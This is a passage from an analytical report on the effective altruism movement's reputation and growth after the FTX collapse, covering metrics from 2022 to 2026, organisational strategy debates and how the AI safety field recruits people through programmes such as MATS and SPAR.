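| New pledges, Giving What We Can | +22% | −44% |
| Number of donors, all giving organisations | −7% | −4% |
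| Money from smaller donors | −13% | +24% |

Where the two authors measured the same thing, they mostly agreed that it had fallen. The memo reports falls of 1 per cent for CEA's newsletter, 18 per cent for its introductory online course and 21 per cent for attendance at EA Global. The growth came from elsewhere, above all from the 80,000 Hours newsletter, which grew 74 per cent. The memo also counted the blog Astral Codex Ten, most of whose readers don't consider themselves effective altruists, and a fellowship for secondary-school students. The middle-stage figure of 68 per cent depends partly on two fast-growing programmes whose names the memo's author had to withhold, so outsiders cannot check whether they belong in a count of effective altruism.

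The authors also differed over whether to count how big something was or how fast it was changing. Take an invented mailing list that grows steadily from 40,000 to 60,000 names during 2022, then slips steadily to 58,000 during 2023. Its average size was:

- 2022: (40,000 + 60,000) ÷ 2 = 50,000
- 2023: (60,000 + 58,000) ÷ 2 = 59,000

The list's average size grew 18 per cent in 2023, but its net change went from a gain of 20,000 names to a loss of 2,000. The average is the right figure for an organiser who wants to know how many people the list reached in 2023, but it is misleading for judging whether the collapse in November 2022 did damage. As the forum writer pointed out in reply to the memo, names added before the collapse keep the 2023 average high long after new ones have stopped arriving.

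The memo's projections had a related weakness. For 80,000 Hours, its usual method was to multiply the 2022 year-end total by the growth between August 2022 and August 2023. Applied to the invented list, this gives:

60,000 × (58,833 ÷ 51,667) ≈ 68,300

The twelve months up to August 2023 include the boom of autumn 2022, so under this formula a list that in fact lost 3 per cent of its names would appear to have gained 14 per cent. If the 74 per cent figure for the 80,000 Hours newsletter came from the same formula, part of that growth happened before FTX failed. The memo's author warned readers against trusting individual figures or drawing strong conclusions. Correcting the growth forecast for the 80,000 Hours podcast from 5 per cent to 15–20 per cent barely changed the overall result.

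The forum analysis is more convincing than the memo on whether activity under the name "effective altruism" weakened after the collapse. The memo is better evidence that some related activity did not weaken.

### Did reputation cause the fall?

The forum writer deliberately left this question open. At least four other things happened at about the same time: the publicity for the book ended, the FTX money disappeared, organisations cut back some of their outreach and events, and a very unusual year was followed by a period more like the years before it.

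The end of the book publicity accounts for most of the fall in searches. They rose 186 per cent in 2022 and were on course to fall 21 per cent in 2023, which would still leave them at about 2.3 times the 2021 level (2.86 × 0.79). The 2022 total also includes searches for news of the bankruptcy, so some of the decline reflects fading interest in the scandal, and it would be odd to count that as damage to the movement's reputation.

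Lost funding affected events most directly. EAGx Berlin, one of the movement's regional conferences, had a smaller budget in 2023 and had to limit its size. Lost funding is a weaker explanation for why donors stayed away from EA Funds in December 2022, since donating through an existing website doesn't require a grant.

The published newsletter totals combine unsubscriptions and new sign-ups, so they don't show the cause of the decline. Disillusionment is the likely reason if many existing readers unsubscribed, but if fewer new readers signed up, the cause could simply be less advertising. A member of 80,000 Hours' outreach staff also pointed out that CEA advertised the newsletter mainly on its introductory page, so fewer visits to the page would mean fewer sign-ups. That would make the two declines closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

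80,000 Hours is the closest thing to a comparison case. Its web traffic, new subscriptions, podcast listening and applications for careers advice all dipped in the first half of 2023 and had recovered by the third quarter. The same staff member thought it plausible that FTX was an important factor, but said that 80,000 Hours had spent very little on marketing in the last quarter of 2022 and that its numbers closely follow its marketing. She regarded the fall as a return to a historically normal rate of growth. 80,000 Hours had the equivalent of three full-time staff on outreach, which to her knowledge was the largest outreach team of any organisation in the movement. The quick recovery suggests that advertising could still bring people to the movement's ideas in 2023. It is weaker evidence about how people responded to the name "effective altruism", because 80,000 Hours doesn't carry that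 name.

There is a good argument that even flat numbers were a bad sign. A forum reader compared the movement to a company whose share price stays flat while its sector rises by a third. In 2023, searches for existential risk from AI were on course to reach 3.7 times their 2022 level, and a movement that had warned about that risk for years might have expected its best year yet. But the argument depends on people who became worried about AI coming to effective altruism, and by 2023 they could go straight to AI safety organisations instead.

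The movement's earlier history supports the idea of a return to normal. In 2021 members were already asking why it had stopped growing. Google searches for it had peaked in 2017 and dropped back to about their 2015 level, and the growth rate of Giving What We Can's membership had been falling since 2015. Some insiders said this was deliberate, because after two popular books and a burst of media attention in 2015, the main organisations had turned from mass publicity to helping people who were already interested. Others suspected that the movement had already found most of the people its ideas would appeal to. Either way, little growth in public interest was normal before 2022, even without a scandal.

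But this plateau can't explain the change in donor numbers, which had been rising throughout it. Nor does it fit the newsletter, which had grown for more than two years without a significant setback. These trends reversed within weeks of the bankruptcy, which strongly suggests that FTX was the cause.

Across the giving organisations in the CEA memo, the number of donors had already fallen 7 per cent in 2022, and donations from smaller donors had fallen 13 per cent. Donations from smaller donors were then on course to grow by 24 per cent in 2023, while EA Funds was shrinking. Some donors may have kept giving but moved to charities or platforms less connected to the scandal. In that case, the scandal would have harmed effective altruism's reputation with little loss to the causes it supports, but neither author had the data to follow individual donors from one organisation to another.

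Reputation could plausibly have affected pledges even if strangers had never heard of FTX. Giving What We Can reports that referrals from friends and family were its largest identifiable source of growth in 2024, so members' new reluctance to be associated with the movement could have reduced pledges. Staffing is the main competing explanation. CEA has admitted that it devoted too little staff time to Giving What We Can after 2016, and new pledges reached a record within months of the organisation getting its first full-time leader in years. If pledges depend that much on staff effort, a missed campaign could also reduce them, though missing a January drive would be unlikely to keep the figures down until September.

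Reputation probably explains a good part of the fall in pledges and in gifts to EA Funds, and it may have contributed to the newsletter's losses. The attendance figures don't show the effect of reputation separately from the effect of money. The search totals are not evidence of harm.

### From decline to growth, 2024 to 2026

Pledges recovered first. Giving What We Can recorded about 600 new 10 per cent pledges in 2023 and almost 900 in 2024. Max Klijnstra, writing on the organisation's behalf, reports 1,080 for 2025 and a target of about 1,500 for 2026. The total number of pledges passed 10,000 in August 2025, according to Giving What We Can's *August News* (2025).

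Whether this is a full recovery depends on how many people pledged in 2022. If pledges fell in 2023 by the CEA memo's 44 per cent, about 1,070 people pledged in 2022 (600 ÷ 0.56), and the 2025 figure only equals that. If the forum writer's 70 per cent held for the whole year, the 2022 figure was about 2,000, and the 2025 figure is only a little over half of it. The actual drop was probably between the two. The memo's projection was based on pledges in late 2023 coming in at the pace of late 2022, so the fall it projected seems too small. The forum writer's figure leaves out the end of the year, when people tend to decide about giving.

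Giving What We Can also worked harder for these pledges than before. It made them its main focus in early 2024 and has since been retiring projects that don't serve its new goal of a million pledgers. Early in 2025, new pledges were about a third higher than at the same point in 2024, but the organisation's costs were higher too. Its *2025 Impact evaluation* adds that people drop out of the pledge faster than the organisation had estimated, so the number of active givers has grown more slowly than the number of signatures.

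CEA's own programmes took longer to turn around. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, describe "moderate declines" through 2023 and 2024, then growth of 20 to 25 per cent in 2025 at every stage they track, against a target of 7.5 to 10 per cent. The number of people exploring effective altruism rose from about 47,000 to 58,000. Those actively involved went from 8,000 to 10,000, and those they class as "committing to impact", mostly people at EA Global, from 3,900 to 4,900. They are CEA staff reporting on CEA's success, but they published the counts behind the headline, which makes it possible to see where the growth came from:

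| People counted once a year | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visitors who viewed three or more pages | 31,000 | 40,208 | +30% |
| Newsletter subscribers who clicked a link | 12,354 | 14,535 | +18% |
| Forum users who logged in | 11,318 | 11,419 | +1% |
| People at virtual events | 1,230 | 2,630 | +114% |
| People at EA Summits | 409 | 1,095 | +168% |
| People at EAGx conferences | 2,866 | 3,238 | +13% |
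| Graduates of online courses | 561 | 769 | +37% |
| People at EA Global | 2,294 | 2,943 | +28% |

The EAGx figure of 13 per cent follows from the counts, although CEA's report prints 20.

Website visitors account for most of the early-stage growth. They rose by about 9,200, while the whole group of people exploring effective altruism rose by about 11,000. CEA redesigned the site that year, and part of the increase could come from existing visitors clicking through more pages. The EA Summits, which are small local gatherings, grew because CEA held nine instead of three, though average attendance fell slightly. EA Global's growth is more impressive. CEA says it kept the same admissions standard, moved its East Coast event to New York and sent more emails encouraging people to apply. Forum use stayed level after two years of decline, though CEA had more than halved the staff hours it spent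 there.

CEA's budget grew by 7 per cent to $21.8 million, but by only 0.4 per cent excluding EA Funds and an Oxford office building, both of which it had taken over. CEA also moved money towards newcomers. Spending on its early-stage programmes rose by 24 per cent, or by 59 per cent including marketing and communications, some of which went on improving the movement's image. Spending fell by 7 per cent on one of the two later stages and rose by 3 per cent on the other, while participation rose by a quarter. CEA's claim that it did not simply buy the growth is therefore fair for the conferences and courses, but much weaker for the programmes that first reach newcomers.

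Li and colleagues do not give the size of the earlier declines, so it is unclear whether the 25 per cent rise made up for them. If engagement fell by 10 per cent in both 2023 and 2024, the rise would return it to its 2022 level (0.9 × 0.9 × 1.25 ≈ 1.01). If it fell by 15 per cent in both years, it would still be about a tenth below that level. The newsletter grew in 2025 and had nearly 64,000 subscribers by February 2026. At its old rate of 289 a month, it would have added about 11,000 subscribers since the collapse, but it shrank in the first two of those three years.

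For 2026 CEA is aiming for growth of 10 to 15 per cent, less than it achieved in 2025, to leave time for preparing larger programmes. In November Robinson told AFP that "we're on an up right now", as Khaleej Times reported, and pointed to attendance at October's EA Global in New York, but gave no number. The Trump administration's attacks have made many people curious about effective altruism, and some of them are looking for reasons to dislike it. Web traffic figures for the autumn of 2026 will therefore need the same caution as those for November 2022, when visits nearly doubled because of a fraud.

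### Growing under the same name

CEA did all this without renaming the movement. Its website, newsletter and conferences still have "effective altruism" or "EA" in their names, so the 2025 growth is evidence that the name doesn't prevent recruitment. If FTX had turned the students and young professionals CEA wants against the name, better emails and a New York venue should not have been enough to raise attendance at EA Global by 28 per cent. Giving What We Can's recovery is weaker evidence, because people can take its pledge without calling themselves effective altruists.

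Recovery does not show how large the movement would have been without the scandal. In 2021 one insider guessed that its committed membership was growing by perhaps 20 per cent a year. At that rate, it would have been 73 per cent larger in 2025 than in 2022. A movement that had only regained its 2022 size by 2025 would be about two-fifths smaller than this projection, even if it could accurately report strong growth every year from then on. Twenty per cent may be far too high, given the earlier plateau, but growth at any positive rate would have made the movement larger in 2025 than it was in 2022.

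These totals also don't show who is missing. If a student who has never heard of Bankman-Fried replaces a machine-learning professor who no longer wants the association, a conference's attendance is unchanged. The closest measure CEA has is a count of people who took part in its programmes in the previous three years and now hold a job it considers high-impact, based on public LinkedIn profiles. That count rose about 20 per cent in 2025, to roughly 2,700, and CEA's best guess is that it rose about as much in 2024, when participation in its programmes was falling. CEA does not claim to have caused these career changes. Because it takes time to get from first contact to a job, the count could also keep rising for some time after recruitment had weakened. Member surveys suggest that people become steadily more engaged for five or six years after they join, so the full effect of a small intake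 in 2023 might not be visible among the movement's most committed people until 2028 or 2029.

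## How effective altruist organisations changed their plans for growth

The weak growth of 2023 and 2024 was partly deliberate. CEA avoided publicity in 2023, largely because of FTX, and stopped trying to grow the movement in 2024 because it had too few staff to do so well. It made growth a goal again in 2025. That same year, 80,000 Hours shifted its focus to advanced AI and Open Philanthropy changed its name, each for its own reasons.

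### Keeping quiet in 2023

Before FTX collapsed, effective altruist organisations planned to communicate more. In mid-2022, staff at CEA, Open Philanthropy and the Forethought Foundation, a research group, expected the movement to get more attention as its money grew and MacAskill's book came out. They wrote in *EA will likely get more attention soon* that they were doing more "proactive" communications work to prepare. In September, two months before the collapse, CEA appointed its first head of communications, Shakeel Hashim, because everyone wanted the movement's public image to go well but nobody was in charge of it.

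By June 2023 the worst of the coverage had passed, but CEA still wouldn't seek publicity. Hashim (2023) explained why in *How CEA's communications team is thinking about EA communications at the moment*. He expected more bad press in the autumn, when Bankman-Fried was due to go on trial and several books were due to appear. A press campaign like the one in summer 2022 could produce articles mostly about FTX, and would remind people of the movement just before the bad press returned. It also seemed premature to advertise effective altruism while its leaders were still arguing over whether it was a community or a philosophical movement, and whether to put most of its resources into AI safety.

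CEA would instead use its own channels to describe the movement, roughly as a university whose research and ideas led to practical results. Hashim's examples included the use of far-UVC light against disease and a charity that works to eliminate lead exposure. He hoped that officials and journalists who came across this material would think well of it, which would make it easier to seek attention later.

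This was a sensible choice given the polls. Hashim knew that they showed little damage to the movement's reputation among the general public, but he suspected that journalists and politicians thought worse of it. A campaign would have had little room to improve the public's opinion, and it would have prompted more stories about FTX, which journalists and politicians were the most likely to care about.

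He treated AI safety differently. Regulators were moving fast, and he thought the next six months might be decisive. He was spending most of his own time on AI, without using the movement's name. His best guess was that the effective altruism brand was "neutral-to-harmful" for AI safety work, and he wanted to build a coalition without it. He offered no data for this guess, but his job at CEA was to know how journalists reacted to the name.

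### A new director, and a method instead of a cause

CEA was looking for a new executive director at the time. According to the job announcement, which Hashim quoted, candidates could propose almost any change, including closing programmes, concentrating on particular causes, building a mass movement or a more selective one, or changing CEA's name. CEA appointed Zachary Robinson, who had made grants for global health and farm animal welfare at Open Philanthropy.

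In *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA* (August 2024), Robinson committed CEA to continuing to promote the movement's method above any single cause. He listed four principles: scope sensitivity (saving a thousand lives matters far more than saving ten), a "scout mindset" (seeking the truth instead of defending one's own ideas), impartiality towards the people and animals one might help, and recognition of trade-offs.

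He defended this approach by pointing to its results. Some people ask how to do more good with their careers before they care about any particular cause, and an appeal about AI safety may never reach them. Robinson was one of them. A friend spent years trying to interest him in the subject, which he regarded as "a delusion of privileged tech bros". He changed his mind only after joining Open Philanthropy and talking at length with people who shared his values. He also argued that a community built on a method can change its priorities as the world changes, and that people working on different causes learn from one another. For example, AI safety advocates have asked animal welfare campaigners how to get companies to adopt voluntary standards.

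One argument against Robinson's position concerned reputation. He conceded that in a closely connected movement, a scandal involving someone in AI safety can damage the credibility of animal welfare activists.

In practice CEA gave existential risk more attention than other causes. A third of the main-stage content at EA Global in 2023 cut across causes. Of the rest, 64 per cent concerned existential risk, 21 per cent global health and development, and 15 per cent animal welfare, so existential risk took up about 43 per cent of all main-stage content. Robinson expected AI safety to go on receiving the most attention, partly because most of CEA's funding came from an Open Philanthropy team that works on global catastrophic risks. He thought it would probably be wrong to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animals.

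CEA also stopped trying to grow the movement in 2024. Robinson and his chief of staff said they gave up growth that year to strengthen the organisation first. CEA's annual spending had risen from $6.9 million in 2021 to $25.1 million in 2023, while its staff had grown only from 24 to 34. During 2024 it hired more than 20 people and cut spending by $5.9 million, mostly by spending less on events. The pause corrected a spending boom that was partly a product of the FTX years, but it was not a response to FTX's effect on the movement's image.

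The same caution applies to CEA's separation from Effective Ventures, the charity that had legally housed it and several of the movement's other organisations. CEA began the process in 2024 and presented it as part of building up its own management and operations. The separation has taken longer than planned. In early 2026 CEA was the last project left inside Effective Ventures and hoped to leave by mid-year.

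### Growth as a goal again

In March 2025 Zach and Oscar announced the first "concerted effort" to grow the movement since FTX collapsed, after more than two years in what they called a "defensive crouch". This time reputation was an explicit reason for growth. They wrote that more members would mean more donations and more people in useful careers, and that growth would also be one of the clearest signals to funders, members and outsiders that the movement had recovered.

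Li and colleagues explain that CEA based its 2025 growth target of 7.5 to 10 per cent on what its programmes could manage, not on how fast the movement ought to grow. CEA has promised bigger goals from 2027. It also put one person in charge of growth. In *Growing requires growth*, its director of community growth recalls that she had never led such an effort before.

CEA also took responsibility for the movement's image. Zach and Oscar admitted that by not defending the movement, "we've let critics define us". They took some comfort from the polls, reasoning that if few people understand effective altruism, opinion of it can't be very settled.

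This half of the strategy went badly in its first year. CEA began 2025 with one full-time communications employee, wanted seven, and ended the year with three after five hires and three departures. In *Building sustainable momentum*, Zach and Oscar (2026) attributed the shortfall mostly to a small pool of suitable people, but added that damage to the brand, "real and imagined", made some candidates nervous, which made it harder to hire the people meant to repair it. They conceded that their efforts to improve the brand beyond the community had achieved little so far, and they did not claim primary credit for the steadier poll results.

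Spending on communications seems to have changed little. In *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, a discussion on the movement's forum in the autumn of 2026, one participant estimated from public information that CEA spent $0.8–0.9 million on marketing and communications in 2025, about 4 per cent of its total. Its communications budget in 2023, the year it was avoiding publicity, was $0.89 million, though the comparison is rough because its teams may have covered different work in the two years. By the participant's figures, 80,000 Hours has spent $2–3 million a year on marketing since 2022, or 11 to 16 per cent of its budget, and Giving What We Can about $300,000, or roughly 13 per cent. The participant wanted CEA to spend 10 to 15 per cent, mostly by taking money from events. CEA blames the shortfall on hiring, not money, but the participant replied that it could use agencies and contractors.

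hbesceli, who worked at CEA from 2016 to 2021 and again until March 2026, argues in *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (2026) that CEA misunderstood the problem and that FTX was chiefly a failure of trust. In hbesceli's view, members were at least partly right to trust the movement's leaders less, because those leaders had supported and celebrated Bankman-Fried. hbesceli thinks better governance and more openness might repair that trust, but better publicity can't. A commenter on the 2025 strategy had similarly warned that so much emphasis on growth could look like a refusal to acknowledge past mistakes. CEA staff answered that they wanted moderate growth over several years, and pointed to a published account of lessons from Effective Ventures, without claiming that it was enough.

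The December 2022 survey of members supports hbesceli's view, since far more respondents had new concerns about the central organisations than about the movement's principles. CEA's diagnosis fits outsiders better, because a student who has never heard of CEA can't have lost trust in its board and may only need a fair description of what effective altruists do.

### 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy

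80,000 Hours announced a change of direction in March 2025, about a week before CEA published its growth strategy. It would focus new work on helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, and would keep its existing advice on other problems online. It thought that companies could plausibly build such systems by 2030 and that too few people were working on the dangers. This reasoning does not depend on effective altruism's public reputation.

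The decision still affected the movement's image, because one of the best-known ways into effective altruism now led mainly to a single cause. That made it harder for Robinson to argue that the movement is more than AI safety. In its strategy, CEA rejected "becoming an AI org".

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving, mainly, it said, because its circle of donors had widened. The old name did not contain the words "effective altruism", and the new one did not create much distance from the movement. Less than a year later, *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026), a report for the Spanish news agency EFE, listed Moskovitz among the movement's patrons and gave both names for the organisation he gives through.

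### Whether to keep the name

CEA was open to renaming itself in 2023 but had ruled that out by 2025. The case for replacing the term "effective altruism" altogether is that the movement would lose little, since hardly any Americans know the term and some of those who do connect it with fraud. But the people whose opinion matters most to the movement, such as reporters and officials, would learn about the change at once, and renaming itself after a scandal would make the movement look as if it were hiding.

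CEA's case for defending the name rests partly on a collective action problem. Members benefit from the movement's reputation through grants, contacts and jobs, but each has a reason to let somebody else defend it. *Label distancing*, which means keeping the ideas or the work but dropping the name, leaves critics to define the name. Zach and Oscar believe this is becoming less common. They tell of a job candidate who hadn't wanted effective altruism on her CV until she read a colleague's April Fools' post mocking people who call themselves "EA-adjacent", and then applied to CEA. This is a single anecdote from an interested party. hbesceli doubts that embarrassment explains most of the distancing, and suspects that many experienced members have dropped the label because the community no longer reflects their values, in which case better publicity won't bring them back.

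Another option is to recruit separately for each cause. Hashim favoured this for AI safety, and he also wanted effective giving to grow "without all the baggage of EA". People can want better defences against pandemics without having a theory of future generations or an opinion on Bankman-Fried. Separate recruitment would also make a scandal in one cause less likely to affect the others.

Robinson's own career is the best objection to separate recruitment for AI safety, because people tried for years to persuade him about AI safety directly and failed, and he eventually came to it through an interest in doing good. Separate recruitment also lets critics accuse groups of concealment if they share funders and staff with the movement. The Dossier, a partisan website hostile to effective altruism, claims that effective altruists built the AI safety group Humans First without their label because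 they knew it was "politically toxic" among Trump's supporters. The site's account shows no evidence of that motive, but a group that is open about its funding and founders is much harder to accuse.

hbesceli argues that if the real purpose of growing effective altruism is to staff AI safety, it would be more honest to recruit for AI safety directly than to invite people to consider a supposedly open question when the organisers have already chosen the answer.

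### Recruiting widely or selecting

Supporters of wide recruitment think that many suitable people have never heard of the movement. In the comments on the 2025 strategy, a CEA employee cited a New York University study which suggested that fewer than one in five students who sympathised with effective altruism's ideas knew of the movement. Another commenter said that AI safety was drawing talented people away from the wider movement, which therefore needed to recruit faster to stay healthy. He also saw a tension in CEA's plans, because the pool of people who care about the movement's principles, and not just one of its causes, is smaller, and newcomers are less likely to learn those principles well if they arrive too quickly.

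CEA has tried to do both by varying the entry requirements. Anyone can subscribe to its newsletter, but CEA selects who attends EA Global, and its head of growth wanted to rule out "lowering the bar" as a way of meeting targets. She also asked organisers of local groups not to overreact to the new strategy. She advised them to advertise widely at the start of a term, as before, and then concentrate on the few people who take the ideas most seriously. CEA said it was watching for risks including untrustworthy newcomers, new scandals, worse reasoning within the community, and recruits who find no good way to contribute.

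Selection can do harm too, as hbesceli learned from managing CEA's grants to local groups between 2018 and 2021. CEA judged groups mainly by whether members had gone on to jobs with potentially high impact. An organiser who gave a student career advice therefore had a better chance of renewed funding if the student chose a job that CEA admired, whether or not it suited the student. Assessors can also mistake familiarity with the movement's books, organisations and vocabulary for an understanding of its principles. Over time this produces a community of people who already agree, and growth speeds this up because such people are the easiest to recruit.

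These objections are persuasive about the incentives, though hbesceli doesn't know how much organisers acted on those incentives or how common such evaluation still is. CEA's targets for 2025 counted participation more than job changes, an approach hbesceli considers less distorting. But from 2027, CEA plans to focus on people whose contributions are on the scale of a career change, which brings back the measure hbesceli came to regret.

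### Answering critics, and the autumn of 2026

Some members had objected to CEA's silence from the start. When Hashim set out his plans in 2023, one reader suggested a rule of "no first strikes", under which the movement could answer attacks but never start them. Another replied that the movement's policy seemed to be never to retaliate, and that its leaders had not answered extremely hostile attacks by senior academics. In 2025 CEA admitted that it had let critics define the movement, which largely supported the second reader's view.

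Staying silent nevertheless did less harm in 2023 than it did later. When a critic has a small audience, replying mostly enlarges it. But when the Trump administration attacked effective altruism in the autumn of 2026, the critics already had an audience of millions, many of whom were hearing of the movement for the first time.

In *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, members argued over how to respond to the attacks. The member who started the discussion, a political conservative, called them the most serious public relations crisis in the movement's history. He didn't expect to persuade Trump or his advisers, but thought that some conservative commentators with large followings knew little about effective altruism and would listen to a correction. Others thought that replying would make the attacks seem more serious than they were and provoke more of them. One participant noted that traffic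 to the movement's Wikipedia page had risen much less than after FTX, and was already falling. The conservative answered that people who repeat a political slogan seldom look it up first, which is a fair criticism of using page views to measure hostility.

Some replies did appear, including Singer's *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*. Singer defended effective altruism's charitable work before discussing AI, citing GiveWell's estimate that donations to the organisations it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives. The order matters because readers who have heard of effective altruism only as a campaign to slow AI down would otherwise learn nothing about its other work.

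Several people in the forum discussion complained that the main organisations were absent. CEA's media relations manager replied that her team was taking the situation seriously and "working hard to meet the moment well". She invited the conservative member to get in touch privately but did not describe a strategy in public. Part of the difficulty is that nobody can speak for the whole movement. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, told AFP that having no spokesperson is a good thing, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told", as Khaleej Times reported in November.

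Robinson told AFP that some of the movement's ideas are strange enough for people to misunderstand them in good faith, and that effective altruists could explain them better. He saw the scrutiny as a chance to open up instead of retreating, because "people are curious to learn about us now".

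## How AI safety recruits people with and without effective altruism

People recruiting for AI safety could leave out the name "effective altruism", and many did, whereas CEA had to use it to grow the movement. AI safety could therefore have kept growing while effective altruism shrank.

The size of the AI safety workforce shows no sign of a shortage of people. A count posted on the effective altruism movement's forum put the field at about 400 full-time workers in 2022, 300 of them in technical research, and at about 1,100 in 2025, 600 of them technical. In 2022 the same author had fitted a growth curve that predicted 484 technical workers by 2025, but the updated list had 620, which is 28 per cent more.

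These numbers are rough. The author searched the web for organisations that work on AI safety and estimated the staff of each, so the count may exceed the forecast partly because the second search found more organisations. Some readers said the estimates were too low and others that they were too high. One said that his Berkeley group had about 18 technical researchers, not 10, and another that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed for a Cambridge centre did relevant work. Such errors could change the growth rate considerably, but only enormous ones could hide a decline.

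The number of people working in AI safety responds slowly to a scandal, because someone hired in 2025 may have become interested in the field in 2019. The number of jobs also depends on what donors and companies will pay for, so we need to look at how people enter the field.

### Entry before the collapse

People used to enter AI safety usually through effective altruism or the related rationalist community. Everyone interviewed for an earlier guide, *How to become an AI safety researcher*, knew of at least one of the two, and most were active in one. In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people who were doing longtermist work or might do it. About a quarter had first encountered effective altruism's ideas, or related ones such as existential risk, mainly through a friend, partner or relative. The median age at first encounter was 20.

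The funder ran a similar survey in 2023. Asya, in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, gives the results for 329 people working on global catastrophic risks or likely to do so, including employees of AI companies. They listed, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers:

| Influence | Share who listed it |
|---|---|
| A university group | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
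| EA Global or EAGx conferences | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| MacAskill's writing | 5% |
| LessWrong, the rationalists' forum | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 4% |
| Ord's writing | 4% |
| MATS | 2% |

Sixty per cent of respondents listed at least one programme or organisation that Asya's team was funding. This is good evidence that the movement's institutions shaped many careers, but the figure probably overstates their share of the field. The funder chose whom to survey, partly to evaluate its own grants, and an engineer who had moved into safety work inside a company was less likely to be on its list than a former grantee. 80,000 Hours writes that over 60 per cent of people in the field credit a specific recruitment or training project, but it is citing the same survey, so its figure is not independent evidence.

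The 2020 and 2023 surveys do not reliably show how recruitment changed after FTX failed. Half of the 2020 respondents had first encountered the ideas by about 2015, and Open Philanthropy estimated that people then took two to four years to come to its advisers' attention. If the delay was similar in 2023, hardly any of that year's respondents could have entered after the failure. Only six of the 329 people surveyed that year listed MATS, which has since become one of the field's main training programmes.

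### A route that does not need the movement

The change is clearest in university groups. *AI safety university organizing*, a guide by the organisers of 13 AI safety groups, reports that the number of these groups at universities grew from almost none to about 70 within a few years. Many had split off from effective altruism groups. Some had never belonged to one, such as the Oxford AI Safety Initiative, which grew out of a team within a student AI society and became independent in summer 2024. It describes its role as supporting AI safety research and introducing Oxford students to the field, without mentioning effective altruism.

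Kairos, which supports most of these groups, came partly out of CEA. It took over SPAR, which pairs beginners with experienced researchers for three-month projects, and a mentoring programme for group organisers that CEA's groups team had started. Open Philanthropy, which had already handed the funding of effective altruism groups to CEA, then closed its funding programme for university groups and passed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos. A student who joins an AI safety group today therefore deals with a different organisation from one who joins an effective altruism group.

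A student can go from a campus reading group to a paid job in AI safety without encountering effective altruism by name. After the reading group, the student usually takes an online course from BlueDot Impact, then perhaps joins a part-time, remote SPAR project. Next comes a full-time fellowship such as MATS, which lasts 12 weeks and pays a $15,000 stipend. MATS mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and non-profits, so a fellow may work under someone who can later hire them. A machine-learning graduate can also skip these steps and apply directly to a company's safety team.

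Of the eight career histories that Asya published, four mention effective altruism and four don't. Adam, for example, thought from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening, but didn't expect it in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined the AI safety group's reading group and made most of his close friends there. He met the head of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, at one of the group's retreats, then did MATS at Redwood and stayed on to work there. An AI model wrote these short summaries from people's own accounts, so someone whose summary doesn't mention the movement may still have had contact with it. Gabe's summary doesn't use the words "effective altruism", but it begins with a free copy of *The Precipice*, Ord's book on existential risk.

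The fellowships also now vouch for newcomers, as the movement's social network used to do. In a 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. Thirty-two said it improved their research skills, 30 that it strengthened their CV, 24 that it gave them professional connections and 21 that it led to a reference from their mentor. An employer who trusts the mentor can rely on that reference rather than on the candidate's contacts in effective altruism.

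The funding has changed much less. Asya's team at Coefficient Giving gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and it funds CEA as well as the newer programmes. This probably protected AI safety from the scandal more than any change of label did, because a recruitment system that relies on one large donor can survive a bad public image as long as that donor stays.

### Applications, and the effect of ChatGPT

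By 2026 the programmes had far more applicants than places. Kairos reports that SPAR received 6,000 applications in one round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and that other organisations had also seen sharp increases. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that programmes will train about 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026, nearly twice as many people as worked in the whole field a year earlier.

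Most of these figures come from the programmes themselves, which have an incentive to look popular. Some applicants also apply to several programmes, so the totals count applications, not people. Results after training are even harder to measure. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and 80,000 Hours says that nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety jobs. That is close to the forum count of about 1,100 people in the whole field, so BlueDot's alumni must include many in jobs that the forum count left out. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) found that 78 per cent of respondents to the 2024 survey of MATS alumni were doing alignment research, but only 46 per cent of alumni had replied. If none of the others were doing alignment research, the share among all alumni would be 36 per cent (0.78 × 0.46).

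Judging by the 2026 numbers, AI safety has plenty of applicants but lacks particular kinds of people. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that very selective hiring was keeping promising candidates out. 80,000 Hours reports a shortage of experienced managers, and describes a policy fellowship that drew thousands of applicants while a job helping to run it drew only a few qualified ones. If effective altruism's reputation has put off established professionals, a large number of student applications would not make up for their absence or reveal it.

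The growth does not show that the scandal was harmless, because ChatGPT came out in the same month that FTX failed. Suppose that 1,000 people would have applied to a programme in 2023 had neither event happened. If the scandal put off a quarter of potential applicants while ChatGPT doubled interest, the programme would receive:

1,000 × 0.75 × 2 = 1,500 applications

Its organisers would report 50 per cent growth, even though the scandal had deterred 500 people from applying. These numbers are invented, but real application totals also combine the two effects and leave out everyone who considered applying but didn't.

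Comparing programmes that use effective altruism's name with programmes that don't is of limited help in judging how the name affects recruitment. A damaged name could explain why CEA's introductory course shrank in 2023, but so could the course's subject, since people alarmed by a chatbot wanted to learn about AI rather than about choosing charities. 80,000 Hours attributes some of AI safety's growth to the surge of interest in AI and much of the rest to deliberate recruitment, but it does not try to measure either.

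SPAR's latest jump in applications is more informative. Applications more than doubled in six months, over three years after the bankruptcy, and the movement's reputation did not improve enough in that time to explain the increase. Changes in interest in AI now affect recruitment much more than the scandal plausibly could. The damage to the movement's reputation did not leave AI safety short of applicants, but it is unknown how many more people the field would have had without it.

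### Zabel's case for recruiting directly

The case for recruiting without the movement's name predates the scandal. Claire Zabel (2023), in *EA and Longtermism*, published an argument that she had first written in July 2022, four months before FTX failed. She ran the Open Philanthropy team that paid for the growth of the movement's longtermist side, so she was criticising a strategy that she had funded. Her argument has four premises:

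1. A catastrophe from AI or an engineered pathogen is plausible, and it may come soon.
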